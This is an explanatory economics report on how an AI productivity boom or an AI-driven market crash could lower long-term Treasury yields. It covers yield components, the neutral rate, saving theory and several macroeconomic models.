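# How AI Could Lower Long-Term Interest Rates: Higher Saving After a Productivity Boom, or a Flight to Treasuries After a Crash

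## The claim, and what a long-term interest rate is made of

Long-term interest rates are what governments, companies and home buyers pay to borrow money for ten years or more. The American benchmark is the yield on the 10-year Treasury note, a loan to the US government, and mortgage rates tend to move with it. Many economists expect a productivity boom from artificial intelligence to raise long-term rates. Some expect rates to fall, including a few who expect this whether AI succeeds or disappoints.

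Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment manager Apollo Global Management, argued in *Think Six Months Ahead* on August 29 that AI could lower long-term interest rates whether it succeeds or fails. If AI succeeds and technology companies take in trillions of dollars, Slok wrote, it will be "massively deflationary" and push rates down. If it fails, the bubble bursts, the Nasdaq (the American share index most heavily weighted toward technology) falls by half, and investors move from shares into Treasuries, which also lowers long-term rates. Slok expected investors to settle on one of these outcomes within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

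Slok is no more specific about yields than "a lot lower," and he gives no odds or model. He also leaves out the case in which AI keeps improving, companies keep borrowing to build it, and investors stay undecided. The note is more a warning about risks than a central forecast. Only a month earlier, in *Higher for Longer Continues*, Slok (2026) had told bond investors not to expect a return to the 2010s, when yields were far lower.

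Slok argues that if AI succeeds, it will lower interest rates by making goods and services cheaper. Inflation would drop, and lenders would accept a smaller return in dollars. A productivity boom might also raise the amount people want to save by more than it raises the amount companies want to invest, which would lower the return after inflation. If that argument is right, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, which lower inflation alone would not achieve. If expected inflation drops by one percentage point and nothing else changes, a 5% loan becomes a 4% loan, but borrowers repay in dollars that keep more of their value, so the real cost of the loan is unchanged.

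### Bond prices, yields and current levels

A Treasury note pays a fixed amount of interest, the coupon, and returns its face value at the end. Its nominal yield is the annual return, in dollars and before allowing for inflation, to someone who buys at today's price and holds to maturity. For a 10-year note with a face value of $100, an annual coupon C and a price P, the yield is the number y that solves

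P = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + (C+100)/(1+y)¹⁰

A Treasury note's payments never change, so a higher price means a lower yield. A 10-year note with a $5 annual coupon yields 5% at a price of $100. If buyers bid the price up to $108.11, it yields 4%. The same fall in yield would raise the price of a 30-year bond with the same coupon to $117.29, so long bonds attract investors who expect yields to fall. (Real Treasuries pay half the coupon every six months, which changes these figures only slightly.) Daily moves are much smaller. On November 25, the 10-year yield fell by 5.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the price rose by 14/32, or about 44 cents per $100 of face value, according to Dow Jones' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026).

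So far yields have moved in the opposite direction from Slok's prediction. In mid-August, two weeks before the note, the 10-year yield was between 4.65% and 4.70% and the 30-year about 5.27%, according to FutureSearch's *What will the yield on the US 10-Year Treasury Note be* (2026). The 10-year then climbed to 5.342% on October 1, its highest since early 2002, according to Reuters' *10 year US Treasury yield hits highest since 2002* (2026). It fell through most of November, then rose again at the end of the month. On December 4 it closed at 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The closing figures below for February, October and November come from Dow Jones, including its report *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Those for December 3 come from a Chinese market bulletin, 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

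| Date in 2026 | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 (low of the year) | 3.96% | 4.63% |
| Mid-August (approximate) | 4.65–4.70% | 5.27% |
| October 5 (highest close) | 5.31% | 5.66% |
| November 23 | 4.92% | 5.30% |
| December 3 | 5.07% | 5.42% |

Halfway through Slok's six months, the 10-year yield is about a third of a percentage point higher than before the note, and the 30-year yield is up by roughly half as much. This doesn't refute Slok's forecast, because almost three months remain and Slok placed the turn in early 2027. But the near-term pressure is still upward. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its short-term rate in September for the first time since 2023, according to *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002* (Conlon and Bhaimiya, 2026). Futures prices now imply a roughly 95% chance of another quarter-point rise on December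 8–9, with two more in 2027.

The usual explanations for high yields are energy prices that keep inflation up, growing government debt, expected Fed rate rises, and the bonds that hyperscalers sell (hyperscalers are the few very large companies that build and run AI data centers). Revell (2026) named energy prices and government debt in early September, in *Treasury yields hover near multi-year highs*. Xinhua's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) includes the expected rate rises, and Slok's July list includes the hyperscaler bonds.

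### The parts of a 10-year yield

An investor with money to lend for ten years can buy a 10-year note, or can lend for three months at a time, forty times in a row. The second plan earns whatever short-term rates turn out to be. For anyone to hold the note, it has to offer about what investors expect from the second plan, adjusted for the ways in which a long Treasury is better or worse to own. That gives a sum:

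10-year nominal yield = average expected real short rate + average expected inflation + term premium − convenience yield + fiscal risk premium

An AI boom or an AI crash could act on any of the five parts.

| Part | What it is | How AI could bring yields down through it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected real short rate | The return on short-term lending after inflation, averaged over ten years | More saving or less investment; Fed rate cuts in a slump |
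| Expected inflation | Compensation for the dollar's loss of purchasing power | Cheaper production, or weak demand after a crash |
| Term premium | Extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones | Investors want bonds that gain when shares fall |
| Convenience yield | Return that investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell | A crash makes safety worth more, so they give up more |
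| Fiscal risk premium | Extra yield for the risk that heavy public debt ends in default or inflation | Faster growth brings in more tax |

Economists don't all divide long-term rates into the same components, and many would include the fiscal risk premium in the term premium. This report separates the two because public finances affect the fiscal risk premium more directly than any other component, and a crash that cut tax receipts could well raise it while the sum of the other components fell.

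We can read one division of this sum directly from bond prices. The Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real yield, a return after inflation. At the close on December 3, the ordinary 10-year note yielded 5.07% and the 10-year TIPS 2.93%. The difference of 2.14 percentage points is the compensation for inflation that investors in ordinary notes receive each year. (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives almost the same real yield for the day before.) The same subtraction gives 2.05 points for two-year maturities and 2.11 for thirty-year maturities.

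Bond investors are accepting little more than 2% a year in compensation for inflation at every maturity, which is low for a bond market with an inflation problem. Consumers in a University of Michigan survey expected prices to rise by 3.5% over the coming year, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields measures investors' expectations imperfectly. It also includes a premium for the risk of an inflation surprise, and TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary notes, which raises their yield and narrows the gap. Still, nearly three of the five percentage points in the 10-year yield are real yield.

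This limits the deflation argument. For lower expected inflation alone to bring the 10-year yield from 5.07% back to February's low of 3.96%, investors would have to expect inflation of only about 1% a year for a decade. Slok could fairly answer that lower inflation would also reduce the real part, because a central bank fighting inflation holds short-term rates well above inflation and could cut them once inflation slowed. That is a good reply for the next two or three years, but it explains less of the yield on a 30-year bond, whose real part is even larger, at 3.31%.

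No market price directly measures the remaining split, between expected real short rates and the various premiums. If investors expect real short rates to average 2% over the ten years, the December 3 yield consists of 2.00 percentage points of expected real short rates, 2.14 of inflation compensation and 0.93 of everything else, which is the real term premium plus the fiscal risk premium minus the convenience yield. If they expect 1.5%, that remainder is 1.43 points, about half as large again, at the same bond price. How much premium a flight to safety (a shift by investors out of risky assets into ones they expect to hold their value) could remove depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

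### The neutral rate: saving against investment

Over a decade, real short rates depend mostly on the neutral rate, or r*, which is the real short-term rate that keeps the economy at full employment with stable inflation. The Fed can keep its rate below r* for a while, but then spending outruns what the economy can produce and inflation rises. If the Fed keeps its rate above r*, people lose their jobs. Either way, the Fed has to bring its rate back to r*, so investors guessing real short rates many years ahead are in effect guessing r*.

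What fixes r* is the balance between saving and investment. A higher real rate makes saving more rewarding and makes fewer investment projects worth their cost. At one rate the amount people want to save equals the amount companies want to invest, and that rate is r*. With straight lines for the two curves,

desired saving = a + b·r  
desired investment = c − d·r  
r* = (c − a)/(b + d)

Here a and c stand for everything other than the interest rate that makes people want to save or invest, and b and d measure how strongly each side responds to the rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-point rise in the rate increases desired saving by 0.5% of GDP and reduces desired investment by 1.5% of GDP. If people then decide to save an extra 1% of GDP at every interest rate, r* falls by half a point, and if companies instead decide to invest an extra 1% of GDP at every rate, it rises by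 the same amount.

An AI boom raises c, because companies want chips, data centers and power plants, and that raises r*. For success to lower r*, a has to rise by more than c, and the saving argument depends on this. The effect of failure is clearer, because c falls and a rises. Companies cancel data centers, and worried households and firms save more to guard against an uncertain income, which economists call precautionary saving. Both changes lower r* for as long as they last.

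This diagram does not show the flight into Treasuries that Slok describes, because an investor who sells technology shares to buy Treasury notes is moving existing savings between assets, not saving more. The purchase lowers Treasury yields through the term premium and the convenience yield, and it can do so even when r* has not changed and risky companies are paying more to borrow.

The current level of r* is uncertain, but economists agree more about its direction. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", compared estimates from several methods and found a long decline before the pandemic, then a rise of about one percentage point since 2020. Professional forecasters' long-range projections of the Fed's rate minus inflation fell by just over two percentage points before 2020 and had regained one by 2025. Fed policymakers' long-run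 projections followed a similar path. Estimates from a statistical model of bond returns, inflation and surveys also fell and then rose, but by less.

Christensen and Rudebusch also use four models based on the prices of inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS). Each estimates r* as the average real short rate that investors expect over the five years that start five years from now. All four remove the term premium, and two also adjust for TIPS being harder to trade. (Economists call the unadjusted market rate for that period the "5y5y" forward rate.) The median of the four estimates fell by more than a percentage point between 2007 and 2021, then rose by slightly more than a point by the end of 2025. But at any given time the estimates differ by about a point, which is as large as the rise itself, so they can't be used to determine how much of today's 2.93% real yield is premium.

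The 10-year yield also falls by less than r* if the decline in r* arrives late. If investors came to expect real short rates to be one percentage point lower, but only from the sixth year on, the 10-year yield would fall by about half a point and the 5y5y forward rate by the full point.

Christensen and Rudebusch trace the earlier decline to slower productivity growth, aging populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy precautionary saving in emerging economies. The first of these causes is awkward for anyone who expects faster productivity growth to lower rates too. Fed officials have taken both sides. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argues that AI will raise the demand for capital and may reduce household saving, because people who expect higher wages later feel less need to save now. In the terms used above, c goes up and a goes down, and Barr modestly raised his own estimate of r* in 2025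 because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, and Stephen Miran, who argued the point as a governor, expect AI to expand what the economy can produce so quickly that the Fed can keep real rates lower without overheating it. Their argument is about costs and capacity, not about why people would want to save more than companies want to invest.

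## How AI productivity gains could raise saving and lower real rates: the theory

Anyone who expects AI's success to lower real rates has to explain why people would save more just as they expect to become richer. The standard theory of saving predicts that they would save less. Economists write it as

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where r is the real interest rate on a safe loan. The term ρ is impatience, the yearly return people would want for waiting even if their consumption never changed, and g is the rate at which they expect their consumption to grow. The number γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ = 2, someone who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 2% less. The last term allows for uncertainty, with σ the standard deviation of consumption growth.

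The equation comes from a saver's choice. Lending a dollar means consuming a dollar less today and 1 + r dollars more next year. By then the saver will be richer, so each of those dollars will be worth about γg less than a dollar is worth today, and a further ρ less because of the wait. The saver lends only if r is at least the sum of the two. At a lower rate, people would rather borrow against their future income than lend, and since every borrower needs a lender, the rate has to rise until borrowing and lending match. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps, so people save more as a precaution.

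This example uses ρ = 1% and γ = 2 and leaves out the uncertainty term, which is tiny for the economy as a whole. If people expect consumption to grow by 1.5% a year, the real rate is 1% + 2 × 1.5% = 4%. If AI doubles growth to 3%, the real rate rises to 7%. These levels aren't reliable, since 4% is a full point above the real yield on 10-year Treasuries in early December, and economists have known for decades that this equation overstates safe rates. The direction of the change is harder to dismiss, because doubling growth would still add 1.5 points with γ = 1, which describes people much more willing to shift consumption from one year to another.

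Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, considers investment as well as saving. In a passage quoted in National Review's *An Interest-Rate Fallacy* (2026), he wrote that faster productivity growth "allows households to save less because they anticipate higher future income" and that businesses invest more because they expect higher returns. Barr makes the same argument. Lower saving and higher investment both raise r*.

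These effects can come well before the productivity gains. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that people who expect faster growth bid up share prices, feel richer and spend more straight away, according to a summary by the Chicago Fed. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) gives the examples of a data center project that competes for air-conditioning contractors and an investor who buys a boat with gains on Nvidia shares. Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, describes a broader argument by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. They argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real rates even if people expect it to kill them rather than make them rich, because people who may not live to spend their savings have little reason to save.

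Several features of an AI boom could still lower real rates instead of raising them. The gains might go to people who save most of any extra income. Workers might save more because they fear for their jobs, or households might be slow to raise their spending out of habit. The boom might also raise productivity only once, with no lasting change in growth.

### Gains that go to people who save more

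The equation treats the whole country as one household, so it ignores who receives the gains. If AI succeeds as Slok describes, technology companies would take in trillions of dollars, and much of that would go to shareholders, who are mostly well off. Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi documented a large rise in saving by the richest 1% of Americans since the early 1980s, which they named the saving glut of the rich. Most of the extra saving financed borrowing by other households and the government, not new investment, and interest rates had to be low enough for those borrowers to take on the debt.

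As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose workers save 5% of their income and owners of capital save 30%. If automation moves 3% of GDP from wages to profits, desired saving rises by 25% of that amount, or 0.75% of GDP. With the slopes used earlier, an extra 1% of GDP in saving lowers r* by half a point, so this shift lowers it by a little under 0.4 points. But if companies also decide to invest an extra 1% of GDP in data centers, r* ends up slightly higher than it started.

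Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a full model of this idea. AI capital here means machinery that does workers' tasks, such as a data center running trained models. Companies can invest in ordinary capital, like buildings and tools, or in AI capital, which adds to the supply of labor. Normally the return on capital falls as a country accumulates more of it, because each extra machine has fewer workers to go with it. In Caballero's model, companies add AI labor in proportion to ordinary capital, so the return stays flat until AI hits a limit on data, computing power or organization. After that, the return falls again.

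Along the flat stretch, income shifts from workers to owners. The pay for AI labor goes to whoever owns the machines, so workers receive a smaller share of output. Workers in the model own no assets and spend all their wages. Owners do all the saving, and they like having wealth for its own sake, apart from anything it will buy. Caballero writes the strength of that taste as θ. Once owners' wealth W has settled at a constant level, they consume exactly what it earns, so c = RW, where R is the return. Their choice between consuming and saving gives a second condition, R = ρ − θc. Combining the two,

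R = ρ/(1 + θW)

Owners accept a lower return on their wealth as they get richer. With ρ = 4%, R is 2.7% when θW is 0.5. If wealth doubles, θW becomes 1, R falls to 2%, and owners' consumption rises by only half.

The result depends on θ. If θ is zero, R equals ρ however rich the owners become, and the saving argument fails. Even if the rich do most of the saving, the argument works only if they accept lower and lower returns as their wealth grows.

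Doubling wealth is also a strong assumption. For the figures in the paper, Caballero uses one set of parameter values, which are illustrative rather than calibrated. With those values, capital, and therefore owners' wealth, is about 31% higher in an AI-rich economy than before. Workers' share of output falls from 67% to 62%, though wages rise by about 3%. The return falls only from 3.0% to about 2.6%, even though AI changes production permanently. This is the return on capital in general, since the model has no separate Treasury bond.

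In Caballero's model, interest rates rise before they fall. The economy can settle in a low-capital state or a high-capital one, but it never moves from the low state to the high one if investors price shares correctly. They have to be overoptimistic for a while, believing that capital earns more than it really does. Share prices then rise and companies invest more. Interest rates rise too, because savers compare lending with the higher return they expect from shares. The belief fades as the extra return fails to appear. If companies have installed enough capital by then, share prices settle back, the capital stays and rates drift down to a new, lower level. Otherwise, share prices crash and the economy heads back to the low-capital state, which has a higher steady-state return.

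An investor who bought long Treasuries today because of this model would therefore be betting that the optimism lasts long enough to bring rates down, and that the low rates come soon enough to outweigh the high rates before them.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, get a similar path for interest rates without a bubble. In their model, workers also spend everything they earn, and capitalists, the richest tenth of households, also like holding wealth. Automation gradually raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and potential output by 10%. The natural rate (their term for r*) rises while companies are building up capital. It then falls below its initial level, because workers receive a smaller share of income and consumption is weaker than it would otherwise be. The initial level is 5.5%, which is a return on wealth in general and well above any Treasury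 yield. Solving for the final state with their parameter values gives about 4.7%.

That is a larger fall than in Caballero's example, and it comes from savers with an extreme taste for wealth. Apart from that taste, Fornaro and Wolf's capitalists are so impatient that they value next year's consumption at 57% of this year's. Like Caballero, Fornaro and Wolf present their exercise as a numerical example. They add that if companies can expand investment only slowly, the early rise disappears and the natural rate falls from the start. But they also note that if AI raises the economy's trend growth, as some commentators expect, demand could strengthen instead, because companies would invest more and capitalists would consume more.

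In this model, a lower natural rate reflects weak demand, and the economy falls into a slump unless the central bank cuts rates to match.

In Caballero's model, shareholders cut their consumption in a boom to pay for investment, while Goolsbee expects households to spend part of their gains. Fornaro and Wolf assume that capitalists spend about one extra cent a year for each extra dollar of wealth, a figure they take from Mian, Straub and Sufi. At that rate, a $10 trillion rise in the value of shares would add $100 billion to yearly spending, or roughly 0.3% of US GDP. This would raise r* a little, but not enough to overturn the argument that higher saving lowers rates. The investment that high share prices encourage is a bigger problem for that argument.

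The natural rate of interest and workers' share of output in American business have both fallen over the past 25 years. The labor share moved between 60% and 65% from 1970 to 2000 and has since dropped to about 55%. "The R*–Labor Share Nexus" (Cho and Williams, 2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, explains the pattern through structural changes that move the natural rate and also affect the labor share. On this account, the shift of income from workers to owners need not be what lowered the rate.

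### Fear of losing a job

Precautionary saving enters the standard equation through its last term, ½γ²σ². Total national consumption is smooth, so with σ = 2% the term lowers the real rate by only 0.08 points. To cancel the three points that a doubling of growth adds, σ would have to rise to about 12%. National consumption almost never swings that much from one year to the next, but a single family's consumption can if someone loses a job.

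In S. Rao Aiyagari's 1994 model, which economists still build on, households can't buy insurance against losing income, so each keeps a buffer of savings. This makes total wealth higher and its return lower than if everyone were insured. In a set of Bank of England slides, "Panel Discussion on Long-term R*", Cesa-Bianchi (2026) includes fear of AI job losses among the forces that could lower the long-run rate for this reason. Aiyagari judged the effect on total saving to be modest for plausible amounts of risk, but AI could make the risk larger than anything in the data from 1994.

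Fear of losing work makes people want to save a larger share of their income, but losing work leaves them less income to save from. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, added automation to an Aiyagari-style model and found that it can raise or lower the capital stock. In the pessimistic scenario, automation removes about 80% of low-skilled people's paid work, makes it harder for them to move into skilled jobs, and makes existing equipment lose value three times as fast. The country ends up with less capital than it would have without automation. It ends up with more when productivity gains are stronger, obsolescence is slower, and ownership is wider.

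When Bayraktar changed only the assumption about skills, so that AI helps low-skilled workers move up, capital rose substantially. This is a problem for the precautionary argument, because people accumulated more even though low-skilled workers' prospects had improved. In this model at least, how much people earn seems to affect wealth more than how worried they are. A smaller capital stock doesn't necessarily mean a higher real rate, however, because faster obsolescence also lowers each machine's return after depreciation. Bayraktar places the current US economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

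How much fear raises saving also depends on who is afraid. People who spend each paycheck before the next one arrives can't build much of a buffer, so the extra saving would have to come mostly from salaried workers with money left over each month. They are also the people whose work AI does best. Caballero's model and Fornaro and Wolf's both omit this group because they assume workers never save. If these workers' fear turns out to be strong, both models understate how far rates could fall.

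### Habits and better goods

People get used to a standard of living, and this can delay the spending that Furman expects. Christopher Carroll, Jody Overland and David Weil showed in 2000 that faster growth can raise saving if people judge their consumption partly against what they consumed in the past. A family whose income jumps raises its spending gradually and saves the difference in the meantime.

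Over the long run, habits weaken the standard result without reversing it. Suppose people care about consumption relative to a habit, and let φ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the habit counts. In an economy growing steadily, and leaving out uncertainty, the equation becomes

r = ρ + [γ − φ(γ − 1)]g

With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and φ = 0.5, raising growth from 1.5% to 3% increases the real rate by 2.25 percentage points, from 3.25% to 5.5%, compared with 3 points without habits. Even if φ is 1, so that people care only about consumption relative to the habit, the rate rises by 1.5 points. Habits could explain high saving and low rates in the first years after incomes jump, but not a permanently lower rate in an economy that keeps growing faster.

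Decker offers a different reason to postpone spending. AI may bring better goods, not just more of them. If a dollar will buy something much more valuable in ten years, people may want to save it until then. On this view, falling rates and high saving could be the sign that advanced AI is coming.

Decker's argument fails for ordinary improvements in quality at γ = 2. If everything people buy becomes twice as good at the same price, a dollar buys twice as much, but having twice as much makes people value each additional unit only a quarter as highly. A future dollar is then worth half as much to them as a dollar today. The argument is stronger for things that nobody can buy today at any price. A treatment that added twenty healthy years would be a good reason to save, partly because people would have to pay for those years.

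### A single step up, or faster growth for good

The standard equation contains the growth rate of consumption, not its level. People who are rich and expect to stay equally rich have no reason to borrow against future income. Cesa-Bianchi therefore distinguishes among a temporary rise in the level of productivity, a temporary rise in its growth that leaves the level permanently higher, and a permanent rise in its growth.

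Suppose AI makes the economy 10% more productive and then adds nothing more. If the gain arrives over ten years, growth is about one point higher for that decade, and with γ = 2 the real rate is two points higher. Once the gain has arrived and nobody expects another, the rate is back at its old level, though everyone is 10% richer. The equation gives a rate below the old level only if people expect to lose some of what they have gained. For example, if consumption is 3% above normal and people expect it to return to normal over three years, expected growth is one point lower than usual and the real rate is two points lower for those three years.

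A one-off gain is therefore a reason to expect high rates to end, but not to expect rates below their pre-AI level. Bondholders could still profit from that decline. If today's long yields already reflect an expected decade of AI-driven growth, and investors come to believe that most of the gain has already happened, forward rates would fall even though AI had succeeded. A one-off gain also fits the habit argument, since people whose incomes have jumped and then leveled off save while their spending catches up.

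Investment would slow in the same circumstances. Companies invest heavily to take advantage of a jump in productivity, then need only replace what wears out, although AI chips may wear out soon. Cesa-Bianchi adds that market power also holds investment back, because companies that face little competition can keep prices high without expanding. Cheaper capital goods, such as servers, could let a company spend less on the same number, but it will probably buy more of them, and Cesa-Bianchi expects the net effect on the long-run rate to be small.

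### When the savers are the people who lose income

All the arguments for higher saving assume that the people who gain from AI save at least as much as the people who lose. Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs assumed the reverse in *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper. People in their model work when young, save part of their wages, and live on their savings when old. Smart machines reduce what the young earn, so the young save less, and the next generation starts work in an economy with less capital. The people who own the machines are retired and spend down their wealth. Saving therefore falls, and capital earns a higher return because it is scarcer.

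Under these assumptions, the earlier example gives the opposite result. If workers save 20% of their wages and retired owners save nothing, moving 3% of GDP from wages to profits lowers saving by 0.6% of GDP and raises r* by 0.3 percentage points.

The damage can compound. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2017) describes a related 2012 model by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which each generation invests less than the one before. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) found that better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when the saving rate is already low.

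Berg and colleagues object that these models depend on the assumption that wage earners do all the saving, when most wage earners in the United States live paycheck to paycheck. In their own models, only capitalists and skilled workers save. Automation then raises output per person by 30% to 240% in the long run, and the feedback between robots and ordinary capital accounts for much of the gain. Wages still fall at first, and in some versions take 20 to 50 years or more to recover.

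Berg and colleagues describe who owns capital in the United States more accurately. But they were writing about robots in 2017. Most wage earners who save are well-paid professionals, and the *Robots Are Us* objection is stronger now because AI threatens their incomes more than most earlier automation did.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when the saving of the losers stops mattering. Their condition amounts to

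(saving from capital income) + (saving from AI labor income) ≥ investment needed to keep automating

Until the economy meets this condition, companies still rely partly on workers' savings to pay for the machines that replace them, and very fast automation can reduce the savings that fund it. Once the condition is met, automation can fund itself. A shift of income toward owners can help meet the condition even if it reduces total output, because owners may still receive more than before. Even then, interest rates don't fall unless desired saving grows by more than desired investment.

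| Who does the saving | Effect of automation on saving | Real rate after the buildout |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers, out of wages (*Robots Are Us*) | Falls as wages fall | Higher |
| Owners with no special taste for wealth (Caballero's model with θ = 0) | Rises just enough to fund the new capital | Back where it started |
| Owners who accept lower returns as they grow richer (Caballero; Fornaro and Wolf) | Rises by more than is needed at the old rate | Lower |
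| Households that fear losing work (Aiyagari) | Rises, unless lost income outweighs fear | Lower while the risk lasts |

None of the rows allows for a lasting increase in growth, which is central to Furman's case. Furman is right if AI keeps raising growth, ordinary households expect a share of it, and companies keep finding projects worth funding. The case for lower rates is strongest if the productivity gain levels off, most of it goes to owners who behave as Caballero describes, and the building boom has ended.

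If AI both permanently raises growth and shifts income to owners, real rates will probably rise. With γ = 2, an extra half percentage point of lasting growth raises the real rate by a full point. The shift of income to owners lowers it by less than half a point in Caballero's example and by about 0.8 points in Fornaro and Wolf's. Comparing numbers from different models is rough, and γ = 1 would halve the growth effect, bringing the two effects close in size. But half a point is small compared with the acceleration AI companies promise, and a forecaster who expects much more than that would need to identify a great deal of extra saving to argue for lower rates.

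## How large the effect is in calibrated models and official estimates

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which AI raises growth but lowers interest rates. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the risk-free rate falls to near zero, according to *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post that quotes the paper's abstract. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most human work.) The equity premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Fast growth still produces a high return in this model, but it goes to shareholders rather than bondholders.

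The standard saving equation gives a very different result. With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, growth of 11% implies a real rate of 23%. Uncertainty could bring that down to zero only if consumption growth had a standard deviation of 34%, roughly twice the volatility of American share prices in an ordinary year. A whole country's consumption almost never varies that much, so the explanation must involve particular groups of people.

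### Who sets the rate on a safe bond

In models like Maresca's, where households differ, the safe rate depends on the consumption of the people who buy the bonds, not on average consumption. The buyers are those who most want a guaranteed payment, and the rate settles at the lowest return they will accept. Everyone else would like to borrow at that rate and spend the money, but banks won't lend much against income that people only hope to receive from an AI boom. National consumption can therefore grow by 11% a year while the safe rate reflects the prospects of people whose consumption is risky or falling.

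Shareholders could be those people. Suppose their consumption moves one for one with share prices. With γ = 2, the equity premium is then γσ² = 2σ², and the uncertainty term in the saving equation, ½γ²σ², is also 2σ². A risk large enough to produce an equity premium of 23% would therefore lower the safe rate by 23 percentage points, to zero. The parameter values are only illustrative, but they show how a very large equity premium and a safe rate near zero can have the same cause. Unlike Caballero's model, this explanation doesn't require owners to value wealth for its own sake.

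Workers with savings could also hold the rate down, because a small chance of a large loss has a big effect on what they will accept. For a one-year loan, the exact version of the saving equation is

1 + r = (1 + ρ) / E[(c₁/c₀)^−γ]

where c₀ and c₁ are consumption this year and next, and E is the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. If consumption is certain to grow by 1.5%, r is 4.1%. If there is also a 1% chance that it falls by half, r drops to 0.9%, because an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has lost half their consumption.

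The same formula shows why other economists expect AI to raise rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Replacing the 1% chance of losing half in the formula with a 1% chance of 30% growth gives a rate of 4.5%, and replacing it with a 1% chance of extinction gives 5.1%.

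Chow and colleagues find an effect in the same direction in models with a single representative household, with households that can't fully insure themselves, and with overlapping generations. They propose using long-term real rates to track when investors expect such AI. They limit the argument to long horizons because, over a business cycle, causation can run the other way, with high rates depressing growth.

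Maresca warns against reading bond yields as a forecast of AI in this way. Chow and colleagues are right if AI makes nearly everyone richer, but rates could fall if it exposes the people who buy safe bonds to even a small risk of ruin. In the example above, it would take about an 8% yearly chance of 30% growth to offset a 1% chance of losing half of one's consumption.

A good objection to the workers' version is that workers who fear AI can buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if wages collapse. They would then need fewer bonds. This insurance is imperfect, since competition could wipe out those companies' profits, and many workers own few shares. But the workers with enough money to influence the Treasury market are also the ones who could most easily buy the shares.

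Maresca's model only partly supports Slok, who expects bond yields to fall a lot. In the model, yields fall at every maturity, but only slightly, even when AI spreads very fast.

### A race for wealth before AI arrives

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that AI would push rates up sharply. In that model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30% when transformative AI arrives, and AI takes over all human work. Workers' former income goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital than the others gets 10% more AI labor.

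Nobody in the model knows when AI will arrive. Maresca takes the odds from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected AI sooner. The rates below are for the first year in which households hold these beliefs.

| Source of the odds | Maturity | Without the race | With the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
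| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

If nobody expected transformative AI, the one-year and 30-year rates would both be about 2.8%. The figures without the race reflect Chow and colleagues' argument, except for extinction. Growth expectations alone barely change the one-year rate but add roughly three to four percentage points to the 30-year rate.

With the race, households save about 80% of output at first. Without it they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be so much richer later. A huge rise in saving should lower rates, and it does lower the return on capital. But bonds don't count toward a household's share of AI labor. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that claim and wants compensation:

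interest rate on bonds = return on capital + value of the extra claim on AI labor

Households consume less for years, but because they all save the same amount, each ends up with the share it would have had anyway.

Whether the race raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on which assets entitle their owners to a share of AI labor. If Treasuries did so, as capital does, lenders would give up nothing, and bond rates would fall along with the return on capital. In practice, Treasury holders can sell and buy AI shares, and they lose out only if share prices jump first. Maresca's assumption that Treasuries earn no share of AI labor therefore makes most sense if AI arrives suddenly.

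Maresca's two papers differ mainly in how they model households. In the 2025 model, households are identical, so each ends up with an equal share of AI labor and benefits from the full 30% growth. The real rate rises above 30% once AI arrives. In the 2026 model, households differ, so some can want safe bonds enough to push the rate close to zero.

The effect sizes in the 2025 paper are hard to believe. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less. The interest rates depend on the same saving behavior. A one-year rate of 9.85% means households have cut this year's spending so much that they expect to spend about 9% more next year. If they cut less, the rate would be lower.

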